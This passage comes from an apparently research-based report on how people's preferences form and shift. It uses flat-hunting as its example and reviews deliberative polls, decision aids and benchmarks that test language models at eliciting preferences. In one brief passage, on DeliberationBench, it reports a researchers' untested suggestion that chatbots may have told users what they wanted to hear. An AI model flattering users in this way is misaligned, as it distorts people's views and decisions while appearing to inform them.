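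The case for committing firmly to criteria in advance is stronger in hiring than in flat-hunting. An employer who changes the criteria after meeting a favourite treats the other applicants unfairly. A renter has no such obligation, and can reasonably want a balcony after seeing one. But the renter may be wrong about how much the balcony matters, especially if they are already attached to the flat that has it.

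Holding people to their first answers is also more useful for some questions than for others. A renter who has worked out a budget from their salary has good reason to stick to it, since an attractive flat doesn't change what they can afford. But the same renter may have little idea how a forty-minute train journey compares with a thirty-minute bus journey in a new city, so there is less reason to hold them to a limit on commuting time that was only a guess.

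An assistant can therefore keep the first answer as a record without using it as a filter. Simon and colleagues similarly suggest that formal decision methods could serve as a benchmark for how far people's preferences have shifted. If a renter who asked for a thirty-minute commute now wants a flat forty minutes away, the assistant can point out the difference and ask what changed. The renter might have learned that the train is direct and that they could read on it. Or they might realise that they had stopped thinking about the journey because they liked the kitchen.

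When a renter adds a new criterion, the assistant can also apply it to every flat, including those the renter has already rejected. Suppose the renter now says that outdoor space is essential, and one of the rejected flats has a large garden. If they want to look at that flat again, they probably do care about outdoor space. If they immediately find another reason to reject it, they may have added the criterion to justify their favourite. The test is imperfect because the flat with the garden may have other faults. None of these experiments tried it, either. But applying each new criterion to every flat lets the renter learn from the listings while making it harder to change the criteria for one flat alone.

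## How views change after deliberation and balanced information

Deliberative polls measure how political opinions change by asking a random sample of the public the same questions before and after several days of reading about the options and arguments, discussing them and questioning experts. An AI assistant can make the same comparison if it records what a renter wants before showing them listings and asks again afterwards.

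### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin came up with the method in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have since run more than 150 polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. A full version works like this:

1. The organisers draw a random sample and survey people before they have seen any of the project's materials.
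2. They give participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee with differing views checks it for balance and accuracy.
3. Participants meet, usually over a long weekend, and discuss the proposals in randomly assigned small groups with trained moderators.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to panels of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants answer the original questionnaire again, in confidence.
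6. A control group answers both questionnaires but gets no briefing and takes part in no discussions.

The control group shows how much opinions would have changed anyway, for example because of the news. Unlike jurors, participants don't have to reach a shared decision, so the organisers can track each person's views.

### America in One Room

The best-known recent example took place in Dallas in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on 523 registered voters who completed the weekend of deliberation and a control group of 844. Participants rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The table shows some of the largest shifts within a party.

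| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live and work in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

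The control group hardly changed its views. Among those who deliberated, Republicans and Democrats started out sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals, and their average positions moved closer together on 22 of them. Their average ratings of warmth towards the other party also rose, from 19 to 33 among Democrats and from 20 to 35 among Republicans.

People who began at either end of the scale moved towards the middle on all 26 proposals. Some of this would happen without any deliberation, since someone who starts at 0 or 10 can only move in that direction. But the movement was still significant when the researchers compared it with the control group, whose members faced the same limit.

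Balanced arguments can still move people in one direction. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that many partisans had heard only their own side's case, so a balanced briefing gave them mostly new arguments from the other side. For instance, Democrats who liked the idea of a bond for every newborn raised concerns about the cost of such proposals and the national debt. Asking people whether they support a benefit without mentioning its cost leaves out information that could change their answer.

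### How long the changes last

Most of the changes in policy views faded within a year. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). They surveyed participants again ten months after the event.

| Issue | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
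| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

Participants kept most of their small shift on health care and some of their large shift on immigration. But when the researchers accounted for changes in the control group, the long-term effects on policy views seemed to disappear. They argue that this doesn't undermine a poll's purpose, which is to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh. Participants had also returned to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign.

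That is a reasonable defence of using the results to advise a government soon after the event, but it gives less assurance about what a person will still want later.

The weekend seems to have had some lasting effect. A year later, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Biden and 31.3% for Trump, a gap of 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Participants were also following the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their political opinions worth hearing. However, they were somewhat more liberal and better educated than the control group to begin with, so the raw gap probably overstates the effect. The researchers used the control group to predict how participants would vote given their starting views and backgrounds. Support for Biden was still higher than predicted, mainly among people with moderately liberal scores.

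A later poll, on climate and energy, took place online in 2021 with 962 participants and a control group of 661. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes how software ran the 104 small groups. The software kept a queue of speakers, limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted people who had said little, and asked the group whether it had covered the arguments on both sides. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On many of these questions, support among Republicans rose from around 35% to 55% or more.

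The researchers also asked about factual beliefs, such as whether climate change is a problem, and about how worried people were. Those who became more convinced or more worried also tended to change their policy views more. This suggests that people changed their minds about policies because they had changed their minds about the facts, while what Keeney calls their fundamental objectives may have stayed the same. But participants answered all these questions in the same survey, so some may instead have adjusted their beliefs to fit the policies they had come to favour, as the students choosing between jobs adjusted their views of commuting.

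In a follow-up a year later, participants who considered climate change more important were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress. This link was much weaker in the control group. For crime and democracy, which the groups hadn't discussed, the link did not differ in this way between participants and controls. Deliberation may therefore have changed which issues people took into account when voting. The comparison is imperfect because people rated the importance of climate change after the event, so the participants who called it important may have differed in other ways from the controls who did.

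### Pennsylvania and AI in 2025

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025) reports on a poll of Pennsylvania voters in June 2025, with 175 participants and a control group of 502. These are some of the results for participants:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Give Taiwan military support if China invades | 35% | 69% |
| Raise defence spending by 5% a year | 44% | 29% |
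| Issue more visas for low-skilled workers | 25% | 50% |
| Make public colleges free | 60% | 46% |
| Fund community land trusts for affordable housing | 66% | 44% |
| Protect zoning that allows only single-family homes | 46% | 61% |
| Legalise "granny units" and other extra dwellings | 55% | 68% |

Some of these views are hard to combine. Participants became more willing to defend Taiwan but less willing to pay for a larger military, and more supportive of both single-family zoning and extra dwellings. Neither pair is strictly contradictory, since someone might think the US already spends enough to defend Taiwan, or want extra dwellings only in certain areas. But participants rated each proposal separately and did not have to choose between them. People can hear balanced arguments about every option and still not have worked out what they would give up for each one.

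The poll also had only 175 participants, so it can't reliably detect small changes. Even the rise in support for making more families eligible for school vouchers, from 29% to 40%, wasn't statistically significant.

Organisers have begun to use the method for questions about AI. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to a user's culture by asking about norms rather than assuming them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar account and adds that people preferred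 direct questions to inferences from their location or language.

Both accounts describe participants' final views but not how much those views had changed. *Science and Technology*, a page from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL), does report a change. It describes a poll, with a control group, on using AI to allocate refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and inform parole decisions. Participants were more supportive overall after learning about these uses.

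### Who chooses the options

A balanced briefing gives both sides of each proposal, but someone still has to choose the proposals. For the 2019 poll, the organisers used proposals that presidential candidates and other policymakers were discussing. Experts with opposing views checked the arguments, and moderators invited participants to add their own. These precautions make it harder to present a one-sided case, but they don't produce a complete set of options. A proposal that no politician had taken up would have had little chance of reaching the participants.

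This problem is clearer in the forum on AI agents. Its sponsors included Meta, Microsoft and other companies with an interest in the subject, and its guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Outside organisations vetted the briefing for balance and accuracy, but someone who didn't want companies to deploy agents at all may still have found little to respond to in those questions.

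Groups can also overlook something that matters. In Pennsylvania, one group discussed whether the state should offer early voting in person. NewtownPANow (2025), a local news site, reports that the briefing mentioned better access and higher costs, among other arguments. The group treated early voting mainly as a duplicate of postal voting. It didn't consider that the state's existing arrangement, in which people can request and return a postal ballot at an election office, had caused long queues and confusion. Support for the proposal still rose from 61% to 71% across the whole poll, but readers can't tell from the results which groups had overlooked what.

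An assistant has the same problem on a smaller scale. It can describe the pros and cons of three flats fairly and still leave out the neighbourhood that would have suited the renter best.

### Expected answers and group pressure

Participants might give the answers they think the organisers want. The final questionnaire is confidential, and in the 2019 poll more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. But confidentiality protects participants from their group's judgement, and it may do less to stop them from trying to please organisers who gave them an enjoyable weekend.

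The pattern of results is better evidence of whether participants were guessing at the approved answer. If they were, we might expect them to move in a consistent political direction, but in 2019 they moved right on the economy and left on the other issues. In a 2007 poll in Sofia about Bulgaria's Roma minority, the share who wanted Roma to live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%. Yet the share who agreed that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease that affect everyone" rose from 60% to 69%, and people trying to look enlightened would be unlikely to give that answer. Answers about deliberation itself are more suspect. In Pennsylvania, support for promoting more deliberation rose from 79% to 87%, but participants had just spent a weekend deliberating and could easily tell what the organisers hoped for.

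Group discussion might also make members' views more alike. Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion usually pushes people further towards the side they already favour, because they hear more arguments for it and compare themselves with others who share it. Fishkin and colleagues reply that moderators cover both sides, groups are politically mixed, and nobody votes by a show of hands. The parties moved closer together, so the effect Sunstein describes doesn't seem to have dominated.

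But this doesn't rule out conformity. In a mixed group, people who felt pressure to agree would also move towards each other. A better test would be whether groups with the same briefing drift apart over the weekend, as the markets for Tufano's vinegar drink did. If each group settled on its own view, the other people in the group would seem to matter more than the arguments. Random assignment makes this comparison possible, since groups should start with similar views on average.

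### Information or discussion?

A deliberative poll combines a briefing, expert panels and conversations with strangers, so a change between the two questionnaires could come from any of them. Fishkin and colleagues think discussion is essential. They cite experiments by Farrar and colleagues and by Sandefur and colleagues that separated the parts of a poll, in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. They also argue that information alone can make partisans defend their views more stubbornly.

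An experiment with AI systems suggests that people's views can shift in a similar direction without a group discussion. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six language models for an average of ten minutes. The conversations covered topics from four earlier deliberative polls, with 65 proposals in total, except in the control group, a quarter of participants, who talked about travel.

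The researchers then compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. The association was significant for proposals about US politics (p = 0.02) and about chatbots (p = 0.01), but it didn't appear among people who had talked about travel. All six models had similar effects, even though participants rated some as much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

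However, the conversations with a model didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the original polls, but grew by a negligible 0.03 after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this. Or people may move towards their opponents only when they meet them, either because the opponents are persuasive or because it is awkward to disagree with someone over a whole weekend.

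These results don't necessarily conflict with the experiments that Fishkin and colleagues cite. People can ask a model about whatever puzzles or bothers them, which they can't do with a leaflet. Perhaps what matters is having to engage with the arguments, and group discussion is only one way to get people to do that. But the experiment didn't include participants who only read the models' arguments, so it can't show whether this explanation is right.

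It also can't show that the models' influence was good for people. Hewitt and colleagues treat deliberative polls as a standard for legitimate influence, but accept that models might change minds through a different process and that the experts who write poll briefings can't be neutral. A model that repeated a one-sided briefing would closely match the results of a one-sided poll.

Some polls survey people more than twice to track when their opinions change. In South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, the organisers surveyed participants before they received any information, after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session. These surveys can't show what effect discussion would have had by itself, because everyone had studied the materials before they talked.

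*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce that poll with language models. The researchers built simulated participants from the records of real survey respondents, gave them short summaries of both sides and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The simulated panels matched neither the real panel's starting opinions nor its later changes. Simulations with debate weren't consistently closer to the real panel than a version in which participants didn't interact. If a simulation can't reproduce how a whole panel responds to two sides of one question, there is little reason to trust an assistant that skips the listings and predicts what a renter would want after seeing a hundred flats.

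### Patient decision aids

In medicine, a patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website for someone choosing between reasonable treatments. It gives balanced information about the options and their likely benefits and harms, then helps the patient work out what matters to them, a step called values clarification. For example, a man with slow-growing prostate cancer might have to weigh the risk of incontinence after surgery against the worry of leaving the tumour in place and monitoring it.

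Choosing a treatment with a decision aid is more like flat-hunting than a deliberative poll is, because patients choose for themselves, live with the result and have no group to conform to. But a patient often has only two or three realistic treatments, so a decision aid can describe them all, whereas an assistant can't describe every flat in a city.

There are good reasons to describe the options before asking about values. A patient who hasn't heard about incontinence can't say how much they would mind it, and no patient can say how much side effects matter without knowing how likely and severe they are. A patient asked too early might also name a means instead of an end. Someone who says "I want the cancer out" may really want to live longer, and surgery might add little to that.

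But waiting until the patient has a favourite treatment risks the same shift as in the experiments on job offers. A patient who has started to prefer surgery may begin to say that side effects don't bother them much. One way to reduce this risk is to explain what incontinence or regular monitoring is like before linking either to a treatment, and to ask then how the patient would feel about it. That would resemble the preparation that helped Carlson and Bond's backpack buyers, although choosing a backpack is very different from choosing cancer treatment.

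The order matters for judging decision aids as well as designing them. One natural measure of success is whether patients choose the treatment that fits their stated values. If they state those values only after deciding, a close match might mean that the aid helped them choose well, or that they adjusted their values to fit their choice. Comparing the choice with values stated both before and after patients formed a preference would help distinguish these explanations. The number of patients who choose surgery is an even poorer measure, because a fall is an improvement only if the patients who switched away from surgery would otherwise have had an operation they didn't want.

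### Whether a changed view is a better one

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says the changes in its polls represent the conclusions the public would reach with more opportunity to become informed and engaged. This is a strong claim because it implies there is one set of conclusions to reach. Some results do recur across polls. Support for a new generation of nuclear plants rose from 65% to 79% in Pennsylvania in 2025, and Democrats also became more supportive of them in the 2021 climate poll.

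Other results vary widely between polls. Deliberation cut Democrats' support for a savings bond for every newborn by 41 percentage points in 2019, but in Pennsylvania, Democrats' support for a similar state scheme fell by only 7 points. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell sharply in 2019, whereas overall support for the same idea in Pennsylvania stayed at about 43%. The polls differed in electorate, year, briefings, experts and participants, and it is hard to say how much each difference contributed. But a large shift in one poll is not a reliable guide to what other well-informed groups would think.

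In Pennsylvania, support for free tuition fell as participants discussed its effect on university budgets and the financial aid that many poorer students already get. This information bears directly on the goal of someone who had backed free tuition to help those students. If it was accurate, their second answer serves that goal better than their first. The doubling of support on Taiwan is harder to assess. Participants weighed deterrence and support for democracy against the risk of escalation, and no single fact settles how to balance those. The change might reflect careful thought or the influence of a persuasive expert on the panel.

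A control group can't resolve this. It can show that the event changed participants' views, but a misleading briefing would change them too. Participants' feeling that they were well informed doesn't resolve it either, since people can feel this after hearing a selective account. Opinions returned to their starting point within a year, but that doesn't prove the deliberated views were wrong, because participants may have forgotten what they had learned.

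When a renter's priorities change, an assistant should record both answers and what the renter saw or heard between them. If they accepted a longer commute because of something they learned about the train, the assistant can check whether it is true at rush hour and, if it isn't, ask whether they want their old commute limit back. If they accepted it after reading a glowing description of one flat, there may be no single fact to check. The assistant could then describe the journey as fully as the listing described the flat, and ask whether the renter still accepts the longer commute.

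## Assistants that ask, show examples and explain

An assistant can also alternate between asking and showing. In example-critiquing search, a person states a preference or two, sees a few matching options and says what is wrong with them. The system treats each criticism as a new preference and searches again. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu tested this method on students who, much like the renter, were looking for housing (*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, 2006).

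### Criticising examples

Viappiani and colleagues illustrate the method with seven places a student could rent.

| Option | Monthly rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
| 5 | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No |
| 6 | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes |
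| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

Suppose a student asks only for a low rent but would also like an unfurnished place less than ten minutes away. Option 4 would suit this student best.

A simple tool might show the cheapest option first and answer each complaint with a similar option that fixes the problem. The student sees option 1 and objects to the furniture, so the tool shows option 3. The student wants to be closer, so it shows option 7. That costs too much, so it returns to option 3, and the student can keep moving between options 3 and 7 without ever seeing option 4. If the tool records every criticism, the student gets to option 4 after asking for somewhere unfurnished and then for somewhere closer.

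Asking about every feature at the start can rule out good options, even if it seems quicker. A student who is asked to choose between a room, a studio and an apartment may not care about the type, and may say "apartment" because they want an unfurnished place and apartments are usually unfurnished. The apartment is then a means objective in Keeney's sense, and asking for one would steer the search away from the studio that suits the student best.

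If the tool shows only the best matches so far, a student may not realise that anything better is affordable, because the two cheapest places are both furnished rooms at least 17 minutes away. The tool therefore adds suggestions, options that aren't the best fit for what the student has said but could be if the student stated one more preference.

To choose them, the tool looks at each option that others currently beat. Such an option can catch up only if it is better than all of those others on some feature the student hasn't mentioned. For each unmentioned feature i, the tool estimates the probability δᵢ that a preference about it would put the option ahead. If the student is as likely as not to care about each feature, the option's score is

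1 − Π(1 − 0.5 δᵢ)

For option 4, δ is 0.5 for type, 0.2 for distance and 0.5 for furnishing, so its score is 1 − 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.49. Option 3 scores 0.45. Option 6 is the closest to the university but scores only 0.03, because it would appeal only to someone willing to pay 100 francs more than option 4 costs to save three minutes. Option 5 scores 0 because other options offer each of its features for less. A tool that selected for variety might well suggest it, since it differs from option 1 in every respect.

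Under this rule, an assistant would suggest a flat that costs more and is further away than another only if the flat had some other advantage, such as a garden. This should keep out most pure decoys without hiding flats a renter might have good reason to want.

In simulations with nine preferences to find, this rule uncovered about 86% of them, compared with 18% for a varied set of options and 5% for random ones. But the simulated students behaved as the rule assumes people do, stating a hidden preference whenever a suggestion made it worth stating, so the experiments with real students are more informative.

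In the first study, 63 people used a public website that showed either six matches, or three matches and three suggestions. Those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial ones, and the others added 0.64. In the second study, 40 students used both versions, half in each order. They then went through all 100 listings and picked their favourite. The table shows how often this favourite matched the choice they had made with each version.

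| Order | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without | 72% | 67% |

The abstract says that suggestions improved people's chances by "up to 78%", which matches the relative increase from 45% to 80%. But the 80% comes from students on their second search, who had already practised. Comparing only first searches is fairer, and in those 72% succeeded with suggestions and 45% without. The difference is still large, but its exact size is uncertain because each group had about 20 students.

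Students also chose places that cost about 7% more when they saw suggestions. Viappiani and colleagues take this as a sign of greater satisfaction, reasoning that people pay more only for something they like better. But the suggestions may have steered students toward more expensive places. If a student starts by asking for a low rent, the cheapest places are already matches, so the suggestions will tend to cost more. Students could still change their minds when they saw every listing, which makes this explanation less likely, but the suggestions they had already seen might have influenced what they looked for in the full list.

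### Letting a language model ask the questions

A language model can ask people questions that nobody wrote in advance, which is called generative elicitation. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 question people for five minutes and then predict their answers to new cases. The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which news articles people would like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses look valid. GPT-4 asked some people open-ended questions and others yes-or-no questions. For a third group, it made up examples, such as an article on fusion cuisine, and asked people to judge them. Other participants described their preferences in writing or labelled real articles instead.

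GPT-4 predicted people's answers better after asking them open-ended questions than after reading descriptions they had written themselves, except on the moral question, where the two methods did about equally well. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and said the questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. But for email addresses, only showing people made-up examples led to significantly better predictions than having no information about the person. Many people have a view about a particular address when they see it, though few could list the rules for a valid one.

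Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions had changed people's views. For each test case, they compared the number of people who said yes after talking to GPT-4 with the number who did after writing a description, and found no overall shift. That is reassuring, but individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

Models can also learn to ask better questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) removed details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded a small model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share it recovered from 28% to 78%. When it couldn't ask any questions, training made almost no difference, so the improvement came from its questions rather than from better guessing.

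The researchers then gave 76 people photographs to recreate with an image generator. People using the trained model produced closer matches and answered fewer questions, an average of 2.8 compared with 4.9 for the untrained model. Its questions were about 20 words longer and people wrote longer answers, but they still finished sooner. Participants had left useful details out of their requests even though the photograph was in front of them. A renter who already knows exactly what they want could benefit from the same kind of training. But the photograph never changed, and M R and colleagues acknowledge their results may not extend to people whose preferences are uncertain or still developing.

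### How many questions to ask

Every question takes effort to answer, so an assistant also has to decide when to stop asking and guess. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, analyse this choice with a simple model. If there are n features to settle, and the assistant asks about k of them and guesses B of the others wrongly, the user's benefit is

U = n − k − B

A question therefore burdens the user as much as a wrong guess does. It is worth asking only if the answer also helps the assistant guess other features, which it often does because preferences tend to be correlated.

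Suppose there are ten features and two types of renter. Eighty percent of renters want a modern flat in the centre, and the other 20% want an older one near a park. On each feature, a renter has a 10% chance of differing from their type. If the assistant asks nothing, it does best on average by assuming everyone belongs to the majority. If it asks about one feature, it can guess the renter's type from the answer.

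| | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 9.00 | 1.00 | 7.40 |
| One question | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

An assistant designed to maximise the average benefit would ask nothing, because the average is 0.02 higher when it doesn't ask. The minority would then get flats that were wrong on nine out of ten features. Park and colleagues conclude that asking more questions can reduce this kind of inequality, and that a developer who cares about it should have the assistant ask more than the average benefit alone would justify.

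The model assumes that people know their own preferences and can state them when asked. If a renter doesn't know whether they would like an older building, answering the question takes effort, and the answer may mislead the assistant.

### What questions can't reach

Saracay and colleagues describe three commercial shopping assistants, ChatGPT Shopping Research, Perplexity Shopping and Amazon's Rufus, that ask users in a chat what they want, then search for products and recommend some to choose from. General chatbots often ask first too. For example, Park and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which ChatGPT answers a vague request by asking for details. Asking first works well if people can answer the questions, but Saracay and colleagues argue that shoppers often can't.

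They borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of feature:

- **Search features** are ones people can state a preference about straight away, such as price or size.
- **Experience features** are ones people can judge only when they see examples.
- **Credence features** are ones people need some technical knowledge to judge, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell.

For a renter, the maximum rent would usually be a search feature, the feel of a room an experience feature, and an energy rating a credence feature.

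Their model, CoPref, applies this to simulated shoppers. Each shopper starts with only a few preferences and gains more as the assistant brings up other features in the right way. A question is enough for a search feature, but an experience feature needs an example and a credence feature needs an explanation. Shoppers never lose or change a preference they have gained.

The sweater study described earlier partly supports this rule, since people usually stated a preference after getting the example or explanation they had asked for. But because they chose which kind of help they got, the study doesn't show that an explanation nobody asked for works as well, or that people who asked for an explanation would have learned less from an example.

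Saracay and colleagues used CoPref to build a benchmark called CoShop, with 300 simulated shoppers looking for clothes, films and books. Each shopper is based on a real customer and has a hidden target, the last item that customer bought or rated highly. The assistant has up to five exchanges with the shopper, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, judging only by the preferences they have gained so far. The assistant succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

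Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, but only 27.6% when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when shoppers could answer any question, and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these scores don't show how well current assistants would do. The difference between GPT-5.2's two scores is more informative, because it shows how much the model depended on shoppers who could answer its questions.

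None of the five models tested uncovered more than 54% of shoppers' preferences on average. They asked many questions and showed examples, but typically gave no explanations. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions, and about a fifth of its questions were requests to confirm something shoppers had already made clear.

Shoppers also sometimes missed the right item when the assistant recommended it. GPT-5.2 included the target among its recommendations in 65% of the clothing tasks, but shoppers picked it in only 56%. Some of the models' reports left out features that distinguished the target, and some shoppers hadn't gained the preferences they needed to recognise it. Real shoppers may also miss it because answering an assistant's questions can make people check its recommendations less carefully.

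The researchers then replaced the descriptions of items shown during the conversation with ones that mentioned every feature in the catalogue. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. This suggests that an assistant showing a renter an example should mention features the renter hasn't brought up, rather than just confirm that the flat meets the requirements the renter has given so far.

But simulated shoppers take in everything they read. The clothing catalogue has 77 features, and few people would read all of them to buy one shirt, let alone form a view about each. A renter might get more from an assistant that picked out two or three unfamiliar features per flat, but the experiment didn't test this.

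CoShop also sorts features in a questionable way, using purchase records rather than asking people. A feature counts as a search feature if the customer picked it more often than expected from its share of the catalogue. It counts as a credence feature if it is rare in the catalogue or the customer picked it less often than expected. As a result, the author of a book is a credence feature for every simulated reader, even though people can say which writers they like without a technical explanation. Some of the low scores, especially for books, may reflect rules like this.

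### Preferences that appear along the way

*ACCORD* (2026) describes another benchmark, in which an assistant buys a product or books a trip for a simulated user. Some of the user's preferences are "triggered", meaning they form only when the assistant mentions the relevant feature. For example, a user buying running shoes may not know that some have carbon-fibre plates, but want them after hearing about a pair that has them. If the assistant asks a general question, such as whether anything else matters, the user doesn't mention the plates.

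The table shows how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, satisfied different kinds of preference when it completed the task. A score of 1 means it fully satisfied them.

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, but unstated until the assistant asks | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible to meet, with an acceptable alternative | 0.82 | 0.61 |
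| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

In shopping, every model did worst on triggered preferences, with scores between 0.09 and 0.30. These scores are rough because the 100 shopping tasks contained only about 35 such preferences. In travel, several models had at least as much trouble with preferences that no option could meet. The assistant had to notice the problem, tell the user and find out what they would accept instead. A renter who wants two rooms at a price nobody in the area charges also has a preference that no option can meet.

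Travel scores for triggered preferences may be higher because each booking had only about 14 options, while the shopping catalogue has more than a million products. With so few travel options, an assistant has a fair chance of picking one that satisfies a preference it never learned about.

The models wrote very little to the user. In shopping, DeepSeek-V3.2 typically bought something without sending any messages. Instructing the models to consider before each step whether they were unsure about the user's preferences did not consistently improve results. This is unsurprising for triggered preferences, because even an assistant that notices it doesn't know the user's shoe size has no obvious reason to be unsure about carbon-fibre plates.

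### Training a model to help people form their goals

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, tried training instead of instructions. They start from a common situation in which someone asks a chatbot for an essay with an unusual tone, but doesn't know which tone when the chatbot asks. The person may discover which tone they want only by reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant.

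The simulated users have goals arranged in a hierarchy from vague to specific. A user who wants a poem might begin with "includes an animal". Below that is "includes a pet", and below that are "includes a cat" and "is set indoors". Users can ask only for goals they have already discovered, and can discover a goal only after discovering the more general one above it.

Let Iₜ be the set of goals the user has discovered by turn t, and R(Iₜ) the undiscovered goals directly below them. After the assistant's reply rₜ, the basic update rule is

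Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {g in R(Iₜ) : rₜ asks about g or shows it}

If the assistant writes a poem about a dog, the user may realise that they want a pet. They can't yet say what kind, so asking them doesn't help, but offering a choice between a cat and a rabbit does. After seeing enough related examples that aren't quite right, the user also begins to recognise the goal and can refer to it vaguely.

The assistant's reward for each reply is the number of goals it helped the user discover, less a penalty for length:

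Reward = |Iₜ₊₁| − |Iₜ| − min(λ × max(0, length − τ), 1)

Here τ is the length at which the penalty starts and λ sets how fast it grows. The penalty can't exceed 1, so a reply that uncovers one goal never scores below zero. Without the penalty, an assistant could score well by putting as many possibilities as possible into every reply.

Kim and colleagues built the hierarchies by working backwards from existing stories, articles and drawings. A language model listed everything that was true of a story and then made the list progressively vaguer. The researchers used simulated conversations to train two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The table gives the share of goals that simulated users discovered with different versions of Llama, leaving out goals that every model or no model uncovered.

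| Version of Llama | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.2% | 49.1% | 45.6% |
| Told to help users discover their goals | 37.7% | 43.6% | 40.0% |
| CollabLLM, trained earlier to collaborate and clarify | 37.3% | 45.8% | 43.0% |
| DiscoverLLM | 42.4% | 49.0% | 51.6% |

DiscoverLLM did better on stories and drawings but not on technical writing. Kim and colleagues think it varied the structure of articles too much, even though the genre's conventions largely determine that structure. On stories, the best version of Qwen rose from 39.0% to 45.2% and used about a third fewer words. The most successful versions alternated between offering several possibilities and developing one of them. A version trained only to imitate good conversations offered alternatives at almost every turn, and its users discovered fewer goals.

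The versions of Llama that mainly asked clarifying questions did worse than the original. But the researchers had built simulated users who couldn't answer questions about goals they hadn't discovered, so the result doesn't show that such questions are useless. Li and colleagues questioned real people and found that open-ended questions drew out a lot of useful information. Which result applies better to the renter depends on how much the renter already knows.

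To see whether the training helped real people, Kim and colleagues had 75 participants write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen and then rate the interaction out of 10.

| Version of Qwen | Rated the interaction 8 or higher |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| Told to help users discover their goals | 72% |
| DiscoverLLM | 84% |

If the groups were about equal in size, the gap between 80% and 84% is a difference of one person. People using DiscoverLLM also spent less time on the task and were satisfied earlier in the conversation. Some said it anticipated their thoughts, while others found its options overwhelming or rather standard. The study suggests that people liked working with the trained model at least as much as with the original, but it doesn't show that they ended up with a clearer idea of what they wanted.

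### Discovering a want or creating one

CoShop, *ACCORD* and DiscoverLLM all give simulated users a hidden target, so a simulated shopper who asks for carbon-fibre plates in running shoes has discovered a preference that the designers put there. When a real runner asks for the plates after an assistant has praised them, nobody knows whether the runner was already disposed to want them or would have been just as keen on another feature if the assistant had praised that instead.

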